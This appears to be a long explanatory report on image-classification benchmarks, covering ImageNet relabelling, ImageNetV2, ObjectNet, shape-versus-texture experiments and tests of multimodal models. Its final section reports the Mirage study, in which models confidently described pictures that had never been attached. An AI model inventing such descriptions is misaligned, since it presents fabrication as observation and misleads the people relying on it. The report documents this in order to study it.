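The 12% is an estimate by people, who also make mistakes. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier stage of the project, in which annotators rechecked difficult pictures where the answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o differed from their new labels. The annotators did not know which suggestion came from the model, and in about half of the cases they adopted its answer or added it to their own.

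### Scores on the new labels

ReImageNet uses the same kind of multi-label accuracy as Shankar and colleagues. Let Lᵢ be the set of valid labels for picture i, and let Lᵢ* be the same set with synonymous classes added, such as "laptop" for "notebook computer". If pᵢ is the system's answer, I is the set of test pictures and N is the set of pictures with no valid label, then

accuracy = (1/|I∖N|) Σᵢ αᵢ, where αᵢ = 1 if pᵢ is in Lᵢ* and 0 otherwise.

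The sum leaves out the pictures in N. One picture originally labeled only "computer mouse" now has eight labels, including "desk" and "computer keyboard", and any of them counts as correct.

The table compares the two kinds of label on the 48,114 pictures that have at least one valid label. SigLIP 2 learned by matching pictures to text, and the last two systems are supervised classifiers.

| System | Original labels | ReImageNet |
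|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (Google, multimodal) | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI, multimodal) | 72.5% | 77.6% |
| SigLIP 2, largest version | 86.7% | 89.0% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| EVA-02 | 91.3% | 91.4% |

The number of valid labels made little difference to scores, although accepting several could make the test easier. GPT-5.4 scored 76.7% on pictures with two valid labels and 79.0% on those with six or more. Crowded pictures offer more correct answers, but Volkov and colleagues point out that they are also harder to make out.

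EVA-02's score barely changed because large gains and losses cancelled out. Of the pictures with a wrong original label, 4,150 do show something from the list. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 had matched the wrong label on at least 1,360 of these, and those answers no longer count as correct. On about 1,400 others, its answer matched the new label and now counts as correct. EVA-02 was trained on pictures that ImageNet's makers gathered by the same searches and votes, so it had probably learned some of their mistakes too.

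GPT-5.4, the general model, gave a valid answer for about 44% of those 4,150 pictures, whose original labels were wrong, compared with 34% for EVA-02. Part of this advantage may come from the second pass, in which the annotators saw suggestions from other multimodal models and may have accepted some of them too readily.

Earlier relabelling projects would have led to different conclusions about the same two systems. Volkov and colleagues scored both on several sets of labels.

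| Labels | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.3% | 90.7% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 77.5% | 91.4% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 78.2% | 96.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 73.9% | 84.7% |
| ReImageNet | 77.6% | 91.4% |

The original scores here cover all 50,000 pictures. Shankar's team labelled 20,000 and Tsipras's team 10,000, but on the original labels each system scores almost the same on these smaller sets as on the full set, so the choice of pictures explains little of the change in scores. Compared with the original labels, Shankar's labels raise EVA-02's score by nearly six points, while Tsipras's lower it by six. Audits can also be wrong, and Tsipras's team used untrained annotators, who probably rejected many correct labels. For pictures whose original label they had replaced with a single different one, EVA-02's answer was valid in ReImageNet 77% of the time.

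### Why a general model can trail a specialised one

Wrong labels explain only part of the gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02. On the 28,685 pictures whose only valid label matches the original one, EVA-02 scored 96.9% and GPT-5.4 scored 80.9%.

EVA-02 has two advantages on this test. It trained on labelled examples of the same 1,000 classes, so it learned how ImageNet's labels distinguish similar classes. Volkov and colleagues also chose it because it was the most accurate ImageNet classifier on a public leaderboard, which favours systems that suit the original labels.

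GPT-5.4, by contrast, answered in its own words, and a separate program matched its answer to the nearest class name. This can cause a reasonable answer to be marked wrong. For instance, the answer "seagull" cannot be exactly right, because ImageNet has no such class.

The answer format can change a score by more than most improvements to the models do. Kisel and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same 625 pictures with different sets of answer choices, and scored it on the original labels.

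| Answers offered | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct class and three random ones | 99.6% |
| The correct class and three that EVA-02 tends to confuse with it | 90.7% |
| All 1,000 classes | 74.7% |

When the wrong answers are chosen at random, a model can pick the right dog breed because the other three answers are not dogs. A score of 99.6% on such a test is therefore not evidence that the model can tell breeds apart.

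Small changes to the request also affected accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL scored 64.2% when it answered with class names, but 48.0% when it had to answer with class numbers. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 86.0% when each request contained ten pictures of the same class instead of a random mixture, because it tended to give all ten the same label.

For 27% of pictures, another multimodal model, LLaVA-OneVision, gave an answer that was not on the list. Earlier studies had counted all such answers as wrong. When Kisel and colleagues matched them to the nearest class instead, the model's accuracy rose from 43.4% to 52.7%, and it reached 62.0% when the model could answer freely from the start.

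GPT-4o scored 70.9% with free answers and 76.4% with the list and nearest-class matching. If GPT-5.4 behaves similarly, it could score several points above its 77.6% on this test, but it would still trail EVA-02. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.4 with newer models.

A small test on weasels, minks, polecats and ferrets shows how much labels can affect a comparison between models. On the original labels, GPT-4o was right about 102 of 159 pictures and EVA-02 about 117. After an expert relabelled the pictures, GPT-4o was right about 134 and EVA-02 about 128. A lead of six pictures is too small to show that GPT-4o is better at recognising these animals, but EVA-02's original lead came from labels that were often wrong.

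### ImageNetV2: new pictures gathered in the old way

Correcting labels cannot show whether networks have become too closely adapted to those particular pictures. Many researchers legitimately adjust their networks after seeing results on the validation set, and over the years this could inflate scores in the same way as Baidu's extra submissions.

Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros had earlier studied a related problem, dataset bias, by measuring how well models trained on one collection of pictures worked on others. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that such comparisons cannot settle the question. Collections differ in many ways, so a drop in accuracy is unsurprising, and Torralba and Efros did not use previously unseen pictures.

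Recht's team therefore tried to rebuild ImageNet's test. They collected pictures uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals, and gave Mechanical Turk workers nearly the same instructions. The result, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 pictures, ten for each class.

All the networks did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best network's top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equivalent to about five years of progress.

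Recht and colleagues divided the rise in error into three parts. Let E_old and E_new be a network's error on the two test sets, and let E_D and E_D′ be its error on the much larger populations of pictures that the two sets represent. Then

E_new − E_old = (E_D − E_old) + (E_D′ − E_D) + (E_new − E_D′).

The first bracket is the effect of adapting to the old test pictures, the second is the difference between the two populations, and the third is chance. With 10,000 pictures, chance should change a score by at most about one point.

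If adaptation were the main cause, the newest networks should have lost the most, because researchers had had the longest time to tune them. In fact they lost slightly less. The scores closely followed the line

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%.

A network that scores 70% on the old test would score 57.5% on the new one, and a network that scores 80% would score 68.6%. A gain of ten points on the old pictures therefore corresponds to a gain of about eleven on the new ones, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. This is good evidence that their improvements were real, but it does not rule out a form of adaptation to the old test that makes every network lose the same number of points on the new one.

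That left the difference between the populations to investigate, so the team built three test sets from the same candidate pictures, each with a different rule for how many workers had to agree that a picture showed the class.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average share of workers who selected each picture | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original pictures' shares | 73% | −11.8 points |
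| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The labels were correct in all three sets, but accuracy differed by 14 points, so an ImageNet score depends heavily on how easy the chosen pictures are.

In a simple model, harder pictures lower every score without changing the ranking. Suppose each network has a skill s, all pictures in a test have the same difficulty μ, and the network is right with probability Φ(s − μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a test with μ = 0, networks with skills of 1 and 0.5 score 84.1% and 69.1%. If μ rises to 0.4, they score 72.6% and 54.0%. Both scores fall by more than ten points, but the better network loses less. Recht and colleagues used a version in which difficulty varies within a test, and offered it only as a possible explanation.

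### A statistical bias in the new pictures

The first rule in the table was meant to make the new pictures as easy as the old ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) that it did not, because an average of about ten workers' answers is an imprecise measure of how recognisable a picture is.

They explain the problem with coins. Suppose every coin in one pile always lands heads and every coin in another pile is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times and discards every fair coin that lands tails even once. The remaining fair coins have the same record as the coins that always land heads, but they will land heads only half the time from then on.

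ImageNet's pictures had already passed one selection, whereas the new candidates came from a pool with many poor examples. A new picture with a high score was therefore more likely to owe it to luck. In a simplified model by Engstrom and colleagues, with n workers per picture, the fraction of the new set that has the intended quality is

n/(n + α + β),

where α and β describe how quality varies among the candidates. The rest of the set is no better than the unfiltered pool. If α and β are both 2, ten workers give 10/14, so 29% of the set would be like unfiltered pictures. The actual pool was not this simple, so the example illustrates the mechanism and does not measure it.

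The team showed each picture to 40 new workers. On average, 85.2% of workers selected an original picture for its class, compared with 80.7% for a new one. After correcting for this difference, the team estimated that 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take 1.5 points.

Both teams attributed most of the drop to harder pictures, not to years of tuning on the old ones. The reanalysis mainly undermines the alarming interpretation of ImageNetV2 that networks lose more than ten points on new pictures of the same difficulty, but it does not weaken the evidence for real progress.

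### ObjectNet and the dispute over cropping

In 2019 Barbu and colleagues built ObjectNet to differ from ImageNet, whereas ImageNetV2 had been made as similar to it as possible. Mechanical Turk workers photographed household objects for ObjectNet with a phone app, against varied backgrounds and from varied angles. The dataset has 50,000 pictures in 313 classes, 113 of which are also in ImageNet. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (Borji, 2021) reports that the networks Barbu's team tested scored about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

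Borji objected that the comparison mixed two tasks, recognising an object and working out which object in the picture the label refers to. ImageNet pictures often show a single object in close-up, whereas ObjectNet pictures show several objects in cluttered rooms. He drew a box around the labelled object in all 18,574 pictures from the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box.

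Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points when Borji cropped the pictures. One network recognised 27% of the bananas in whole pictures and 70% in cropped ones. The gain was only 10 to 15 points over the scores Barbu's team had published, because Borji's own results on whole pictures were lower than theirs. He concluded that cropping explained part of the drop but that a large gap remained. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019) reports that cropping also clearly helped another family of networks.

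The appropriate score depends on the use. Cropping makes the comparison with ImageNet fairer, but it also gives the network the object's location, which it would not normally have. For example, someone who photographs a banana on a crowded kitchen table with a phone does not normally draw a box around it.

Cropping can also lower accuracy. When Volkov and colleagues cut out every object they had boxed in the ImageNet validation pictures, the accuracy of EVA-02, a specialist model, fell from 91.4% to 58.0%. Gemma 4, a general model, fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, which put it slightly ahead. Many of these crops are small and lack the surroundings that help identify the object. When only the largest object from each picture was used, EVA-02 scored 80.6%, still below its accuracy on whole pictures. A specialist's lead on whole pictures therefore depends partly on context and on having trained on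 similar pictures.

### Household objects across world regions

ObjectNet varies the angle and the background, but a stove or a toothbrush can also look different from one country to another. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) tested 98 models on two collections of pictures of household objects from around the world. DollarStreet has about 38,000 pictures from 54 countries, and GeoDE has about 61,000 from six regions. The people who took the pictures also labelled them.

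For each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet, models gained about 1.2 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.5 on ObjectNet, but only 0.5 on DollarStreet.

The team also measured the gap between the regions where a model did best and worst,

disparity = max |Pᵢ − Pⱼ|,

where Pᵢ is the model's accuracy in region i. On DollarStreet, models of the widely used ResNet type were on average 14.5 points more accurate on pictures from Europe than on pictures from Africa. For the best version of CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned by matching pictures to captions from the web, the gap was 17.0 points. On GeoDE the gaps were 5.0 and 6.5 points.

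Richards and colleagues found that the accuracy gap between the two continents on DollarStreet was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. Accuracy improved for both continents, but almost twice as fast for Europe. Some widening was likely as models improved, because a model that recognises very little in any region cannot have a large gap. GeoDE showed no clear trend of this kind.

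Training data is a likely cause, because retraining only a model's last layer on more representative pictures reduced the gap by more than two thirds in early experiments. The study predates today's multimodal models, so it did not measure their regional gaps.

### What training on web-scale data has changed

Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images have narrowed several of the other gaps. The version of CLIP that Richards and colleagues list scores 76.2% on ImageNet and 70.1% on ImageNetV2. The line that Recht's team fitted to earlier networks predicts 64.4% on ImageNetV2 for a network with that ImageNet score, so CLIP's accuracy fell about half as much as expected.

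On ObjectNet it scored 72.3%, four points below its ImageNet score. Earlier networks had lost 40 points or more. The two tests cover different classes, and ObjectNet has no dog breeds, so the real drop is probably larger than four points. Even so, a weakness that looked fundamental in 2019 had shrunk greatly within a few years.

More recent results show the same pattern. ReImageNet marks 410 single-label pictures in which the object is a toy, a drawing or some other imitation. GPT-5.4 was 2.3 points less accurate on these than on single-label pictures as a whole. The largest SigLIP 2 model, from 2025, lost 3.8 points, and EfficientNetV2, a supervised classifier, lost 9.8. EVA-02 lost more than GPT-5.4, at 4.2 points, but still recognised more of the imitations, 87% against 76%.

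Volkov and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2 on the newer test sets and examined the pictures on which the two models agreed. The models' shared answer conflicted with the corrected labels for 5.3% of these pictures in the ImageNet classes shared with ObjectNet, and with the official labels for 9.0% of those in ObjectNet. This difference is small compared with the drops of 2019, but the models agreed on only 64% of the ObjectNet pictures, and these were probably the easier ones.

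### Label errors in the newer test sets

Researchers can use the same comparison to look for wrong labels. If two models with different weaknesses give the same answer and it differs from the label, the label may be wrong. Volkov and colleagues assumed that the models' shared answers are wrong equally often on ImageNet and on the newer sets, and attributed any extra mismatches between those answers and the labels to bad labels.

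| Test set | Pictures | Conflicts on matching ImageNet classes | Conflicts on the test set | Estimated minimum of extra wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 4.7% | 11.2% | 436 |
| ObjectNet, shared classes | 18,574 | 5.3% | 9.0% | 436 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (drawings) | 50,889 | 4.7% | 13.4% | 2,861 |
| ImageNet-A (pictures that fooled an earlier network) | 7,500 | 2.6% | 14.8% | 433 |

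The estimate for ImageNetV2 is 4.4% of the pictures. This is close to the 3.6 points that Engstrom's team could not explain, but the two figures come from different models and methods, so the match may be a coincidence.

The assumption behind these estimates is doubtful because harder pictures can mislead two models in the same way. ImageNet-A, for example, consists of pictures chosen because they had fooled a network. Some of the extra conflicts are probably real mistakes by the models, in which case the supposed minimum is too high. People would have to re-examine the pictures to find out. Correcting the labels would raise a model's score where it had been right and the label wrong, and lower it where the model had matched a wrong label.

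## Controlled experiments comparing people and networks

ObjectNet changed the viewpoint, background and setting of objects all at once, so its results cannot show which change lowered accuracy. A controlled experiment changes one property of a picture, keeps the rest as similar as possible, and gives the same pictures to people and networks. If the change causes many errors in one group and few in the other, the two groups depend on that property to different degrees. Bowers (2022) prefers such experiments to prediction contests because a network can reach the same answers as a person in a very different way.

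### Texture against shape

A photograph of a cat contains both a cat's outline and a cat's fur, so accuracy on photographs doesn't reveal which of them a network uses. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues separated the two cues by giving one object the surface of another. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (2019) describes a cat's silhouette with the cracked grey skin of an elephant, a bear made of aluminium cans, and an aeroplane full of clock faces. People almost always named the shape, while four networks mostly named the texture, with answers such as "elephant", "can" and "clock". This was surprising because researchers usually assumed that a network's later layers assemble edges and parts into whole shapes.

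The standard score for such pictures is

shape bias = S/(S + T),

where S is the number of answers that match the shape and T the number that match the texture. All other answers drop out of the calculation, which can make the score misleading. The table gives two invented networks, each with 100 pictures.

| Network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 67% |
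| B | 9 | 1 | 90 | 90% |

Network B has the higher shape bias, although it recognises less than a sixth as many shapes as network A. Training that merely makes a network worse at recognising textures will therefore raise its shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues retrained networks on ImageNet photographs that software had repainted in the styles of various artists, so that texture no longer predicted the label well. Shape bias rose, but the score alone does not measure how much better the networks became at recognising shapes.

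The pictures also have two faults, which push the score in opposite directions. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don’t See Shape*, objects that the borrowed texture also covers the background, which gives the networks extra evidence for the texture's class. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, point out that traces of the cat's eyes and face remain visible under the elephant skin and give extra evidence for "cat".

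### Silhouettes and scrambled parts

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) used images in which only the object, not the background, had a texture borrowed from something else. Shape had some influence on a network's answers for man-made objects but little or none for animals. Networks could not classify glass figurines or outline drawings at all, but they named some plain silhouettes correctly. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, had earlier judged networks to be more sensitive to shape. The networks in that study classified about 40% of silhouettes correctly, according to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks*, a later article from Baker's group.

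Baker and colleagues investigated how a network could recognise a silhouette without using its overall shape. They took silhouettes that one network had named correctly within five guesses and rearranged their parts. People's accuracy fell to 28%, but the network gave the same labels as before. The team then kept the overall shape and altered only the fine detail of the outline. People had no difficulty with these pictures, but the network failed. It had apparently recognised the original silhouettes from short stretches of their edges, such as the curve of an ear.

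### Noise, unusual poses and adversarial examples

Other experiments degraded the pictures without changing the objects. In 2018 Geirhos and other colleagues trained networks on noisy pictures. The networks then beat people on the type of noise they had trained on, but did very badly on other types. A year later Michael Alcorn and colleagues rotated computer models of objects that networks easily recognised in their usual poses, and found that the networks misclassified 97% of the possible poses. The networks had probably seen few examples of unusual poses, such as a bus lying on its side, because these are rare in photographs.

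The most famous failures come from adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to cause a mistake. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013. The changes can be too small for a person to notice, yet the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

Arithmetic explains part of this. For very small changes, the lead of one class over another behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. An attacker who knows the weights can move every pixel value by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction favours the wrong class. The lead then shifts by

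ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Suppose the weights on these values have an average size of 0.01, a figure invented for illustration. If each value moves by 1/255 of the brightness range in the direction that reduces the top label's lead, the lead falls by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. Two such steps would overturn the lead of 10.3 that "Samoyed" had over "papillon" in the example from LeCun, Bengio and Hinton. Many tiny changes that all push the same way can have the same effect in a real network. Random noise of the same strength does far less, because most of its effects cancel out.

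Adversarial examples are strong evidence that networks and people use different information. Because an attacker searches for these examples deliberately, they are a poor measure of how often a network fails in ordinary use.

### What shading adds to an outline

Many of the classic pictures lacked the shading that makes an object look solid. Cutler and colleagues suspected that this had made networks seem worse at recognising shapes than they are. They took 100 three-dimensional computer models from ten categories, including elephants, mugs and telephones, and rendered each from 12 directions. Combining these 1,200 views with 100 textures gave 120,000 pictures. The team made two versions of each picture, one with shading and shadows and one with only a flat, textured silhouette.

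The study tested five networks and 125 undergraduates in Chicago. Three of the networks were versions of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained in different ways. The other two, ViT and SWIN, were transformers. The students first named the shapes in one set of pictures and then the textures in another.

| | Flat silhouette | With shading |
|---|---|---|
| People asked for the shape | 87% | 92% |
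| People asked for the texture | 56% | about 58% |
| Networks' answers that matched the shape | 35% | 46% |
| Networks' answers that matched the texture | 27% | 19% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the students were told which cue to name and the networks were not. But this difference cannot explain the gap. Even if every answer that matched the texture counted as correct, the networks would average 62% on flat silhouettes, compared with 87% for the students.

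The same figures weaken the older claim that networks rely mainly on texture. The networks' average shape bias was 56% (35/62) on flat silhouettes and about 70% when shading was added. Only SWIN matched texture more often than shape, and only on unshaded pictures.

Viewpoint affected people and networks differently. In familiar views, where an object faced the viewer or appeared in profile, people scored 95% with or without shading. In unfamiliar views, where it faced away, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained 12 points from shading in the familiar views and 8 in the unfamiliar ones. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern from their training data. Their conclusion about networks is an inference from the pattern of gains, and other explanations are possible.

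ViT had named 62% of the shaded shapes correctly. The team then retrained it to name shapes and ignore textures. In one version, only the last layer could change, so the network could reweight the features it already computed but could not learn new ones. Its accuracy rose to 97.7% on shaded pictures and 83.4% on flat ones. Much of the information about shape was therefore already in the network, but the original last layer had not used it. When all the layers could change, accuracy was above 97% on both kinds of picture, even for views from behind that were missing from the training set.

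The network did better than the students on flat silhouettes seen from unfamiliar angles. But unlike the students, it had trained on the same 100 computer models that appeared in the test. A test using new models, such as ten new elephants and ten new mugs, would have been harder.

### One set of pieces, two objects

Shape bias measures reliance on shape relative to texture. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used picture puzzles to build an absolute measure. An image generator produced 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another. Both pictures contain the same colours, edges and brush marks, so only the arrangement of the pieces distinguishes them.

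The team's Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network names both pictures correctly:

CSS = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢbᵢ.

Here N is the number of pairs, aᵢ is 1 if the network labels the first picture of pair i correctly and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is the same for the second picture. A network that uses only the pieces will give both pictures the same label, so it can be right about one picture in every pair and still score zero. With nine categories, random guessing scores 1/81, or about 1.2%. Shape bias had the flaw that making a network worse at textures could raise it, but doing so doesn't raise this score.

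Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained models. The best scored nearly as high as people, and some others scored close to chance. As the table shows, a model's accuracy on ImageNet predicted its score poorly.

| Model | Training | ImageNet accuracy | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | pictures matched to text | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | pictures without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
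| ViT-B/16 | labelled pictures | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| BagNet-33 | labelled pictures | 61.3% | 5.5% |

SigLIP and the supervised ViT have the same basic design and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, but SigLIP solved more than three times as many puzzles. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 72 pairs, of which SigLIP solved 56 and the supervised ViT solved 17. A gap of 39 pairs is far too large to be due to chance, although gaps of three or four pairs between other models would mean little.

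BagNet, a convolutional network whose units each take input from a patch of the image at most 33 pixels across, served as a control. It should have done well if a network could solve the puzzles using accidental patterns where two pieces meet, but it did not do well.

In another experiment, Doshi and colleagues looked for the mechanism by restricting attention, the process a transformer uses to combine information between the patches it divides a picture into. DINOv2's score fell sharply when each patch could draw only on patches one or two steps away, especially when they applied this limit in the middle layers. The score hardly changed when they blocked the nearby patches and left the distant ones. The supervised ViT depended much less on distant patches.

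Training on repainted pictures, training on adversarial examples and silencing all but the most active units were earlier remedies for texture bias. Each raised shape bias considerably but had little or no effect on the Configural Shape Score. Cutler and colleagues found that, on their own test, training on repainted pictures raised even shape bias only slightly. ResNet-50's texture bias, which is 100% minus its shape bias, fell only from 44% to 42% on flat silhouettes. Training on blurred pictures, meant to imitate babies' vision, lowered it to 41%.

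### Broken outlines and black shapes

Two studies from 2026 tested far more networks. In *Contour integration in humans and CNNs*, Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2026) showed 50 people and 1,038 networks pictures of everyday objects from 12 categories, such as bananas and shovels. The outlines were broken into short line segments or dots of light, so recognising an object required mentally joining the fragments, an ability psychologists call contour integration.

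Each person began with a very fragmented outline and saw more complete ones until they could choose the right category. Their accuracy ranged from about 20% to 80%, depending on how fragmented the outline was. Most networks stayed slightly above chance, which is 8.3% with 12 choices, however complete the outline was. Some networks had trouble even with unbroken outlines. Both people and networks classified all the original colour photographs correctly.

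The procedure helped people somewhat, because they could use what they had made out in earlier versions of a picture, while a standard classifier processes each picture separately. This might explain part of the gap, but it cannot explain why some networks failed on complete outlines.

At New York University, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and kinds of training, and published the results in the journal *iScience* on 17 September 2026. Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), a Swiss news report, describes the method. The team altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories in several ways:

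- A solid black silhouette kept the outline and removed everything inside it.
- A patch of texture, such as fur, had no recognisable outline.
- An array of many small copies of an object filled the picture, which kept the internal detail but destroyed the usual outline.

Comparing these conditions separates the effects of three cues, whereas the 2018 pictures set only two against each other. No network reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. All the networks did worse than people when only the silhouette was available.

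The German newspaper Rhein-Zeitung (2026) ran the story under the same headline and reported that AI had interpreted cats as a "crossword puzzle". This is less absurd than it sounds, because "crossword puzzle" is one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and an ordinary ImageNet classifier has to choose one of them even for a black shape it cannot recognise.

Some sceptical coverage claimed more than the experiment showed. Voss (2026), in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot*, presents the gap as a structural problem rather than one of data or scale, and the article's summary for search engines calls it "structural, not fixable". Yet the article lists synthetic training pictures and new training objectives among the possible fixes. A test of existing networks can show that all of them have a weakness, but not that every future network will have it.

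### Is convolution the cause?

Kayyam, who works at the chip company BrainChip, argues in the position paper on texture bias that the bias comes from the architecture of convolutional networks. The paper was presented at a large machine-learning conference in July 2026. The networks' units respond to small patches, which favours local patterns, and pooling discards the exact positions that define an object's overall shape. In Kayyam's view, more data or altered training pictures may change a network's answers but leave this mechanism in place, so the bias returns when the pictures change. Kayyam therefore calls for new designs, such as networks with feedback connections or explicit representations of parts and wholes.

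Kayyam supports this with a small experiment. Networks learned to distinguish squares filled with stripes from circles filled with dots, so either shape or texture was enough to classify every training picture. On test pictures with the textures swapped, the networks classified by texture. They also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. However, Kayyam found the same advantage for texture alone in a transformer and in a plain network without convolution. If networks without convolution have the bias too, convolution can't be its only cause. Stripes and dots may be easier to learn from than squares and circles.

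The comparison between SigLIP and the supervised ViT is the best evidence for the other side. Their designs are nearly the same, so the 54-point difference in their scores must come mostly from training. The comparison also contradicts Kayyam's remark that transformers remain insensitive to shuffled patches, which fairly describes the supervised ViT but not SigLIP.

But both models are transformers, and Kayyam's main claim concerns feed-forward convolutional networks, in which information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. The evidence on those networks is mixed. The 86 models included convolutional networks trained on a billion pictures, but transformers still got all the top scores. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) also found a difference between designs. Three transformers represented textures in similar ways, while a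 convolutional network represented them differently, and the transformers better predicted how well people recognise the textures. The comparison included only one convolutional network, so it only hints at a general difference.

Doshi (2025) found that standard feed-forward convolutional networks do not join up broken contours after ordinary training, but can learn to do so with further training. This is direct evidence that their design does not make the task impossible. However, learning one task through special training does not show that the networks would use the ability spontaneously on ordinary photographs.

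The remaining studies can't separate the effects of design from those of training data. Of the networks that Cutler and colleagues tested, ViT was the least texture-biased and SWIN the most, though both are transformers. ViT can relate distant parts of a picture from its first layer, whereas SWIN starts with small windows, which suggests that design matters. But ViT had also trained on about 300 times as many pictures. The New York and Lausanne studies have the same problem on a larger scale, because they tested networks as their makers had built and trained them.

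The language-trained models that Doshi and colleagues list are all transformers, so a fairer test would train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same pictures and text, using SigLIP's method, and test both on the puzzles. If the convolutional network scored near 17% (ResNet-50's result), Kayyam's position would look much stronger, while a score near SigLIP's would refute it.

### What artificial pictures predict about real ones

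A network can be useless at recognising pictures that don't matter in everyday use, such as an elephant made of argyle socks, and still be reliable on photographs, where an elephant's shape and skin nearly always occur together. BagNet-33, the extreme case, cannot relate distant parts of a picture, yet it is more accurate on ImageNet than AlexNet. The networks that could not join up the outline of a banana made no mistakes on colour photographs of the same objects, although choosing among 12 everyday categories is an easy test.

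Texture is also a legitimate cue. Cutler and colleagues note that people rely on it more when telling similar kinds of things apart, and that it matters in expert work such as reading medical images. Networks tested on ImageNet must distinguish 24 kinds of terrier, and one that ignored fur would probably score worse.

The experiments are more useful for predicting where a network will fail. A network that depends on surface detail should be less accurate when that detail is missing or unusual. Doshi and colleagues found some support for this. Models with a high Configural Shape Score were also more robust to noise in pictures (a correlation of 0.81) and depended less on the background (0.76). Shape bias predicted both less well, with correlations of 0.62 and 0.32. These are correlations across different models, so a third factor, such as more varied training data, could have improved all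 the scores.

A large gap on artificial pictures can accompany a small one on real pictures. GPT-5.4, for example, lost only a little accuracy on the toys, drawings and other imitations in ReImageNet. A plush elephant has the wrong skin, but unlike a black silhouette, it still has eyes, shading and a visible trunk.

People's accuracy also depends on the test conditions. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition*, for example, reports people's accuracy on ObjectNet separately for pictures shown for 50 and 200 milliseconds. How well someone identifies a silhouette with unlimited time is not a good guide to how well a driver recognizes objects when glancing at the road.

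Voss suggests that the New York result could apply to a half-hidden pedestrian or a car in fog. It might, but a car in fog also has colour, movement and a road under it, while the experiment used still pictures of single kinds of object. Estimating the risk would require measuring the accuracy of drivers and networks on the same photographs and video of actual roads in fog.

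## Testing multimodal models with missing images and repeated questions

The silhouettes and picture puzzles mostly tested networks that receive only a picture. A multimodal model also receives a question in words, and may be able to answer it from the words alone. If it is asked the colour of a banana in a photograph, "yellow" will usually be right, whether or not the model used the photograph. Researchers can check for this by withholding the picture and measuring how much accuracy remains. Another check keeps the picture but repeats an easy question with slight variations, to find out whether the model answers correctly every time.

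The first problem hardly affects multimodal models' ImageNet scores, because a request to choose among 1,000 classes contains no clue about the picture. It matters much more for benchmarks made of written questions.

### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

In March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford University published *Mirage*, for which they wrote 200 questions about pictures and sent them to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic without attaching the pictures. On average, the models described the picture with full confidence more than 60% of the time instead of pointing out that it was missing. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate as BYR 3342 and counted exactly 98 people in a crowd. Asked about the same missing microscope slide, OpenAI's GPT-5 identified kidney tissue and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified heart muscle.

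Asadi and colleagues call such an invented picture a mirage. Mirages became more common when the request included a standard test instruction to rely on the visual evidence. With that instruction, most models produced them 90% to 100% of the time.

These rates come from tests through the companies' APIs. Their chat applications detected missing pictures more often. GPT-5 also graded the replies, counting a reply as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing picture nor expressed uncertainty. Even so, the examples show that a detailed description is not evidence that a model used a picture.

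### The mirage score and lucky guesses

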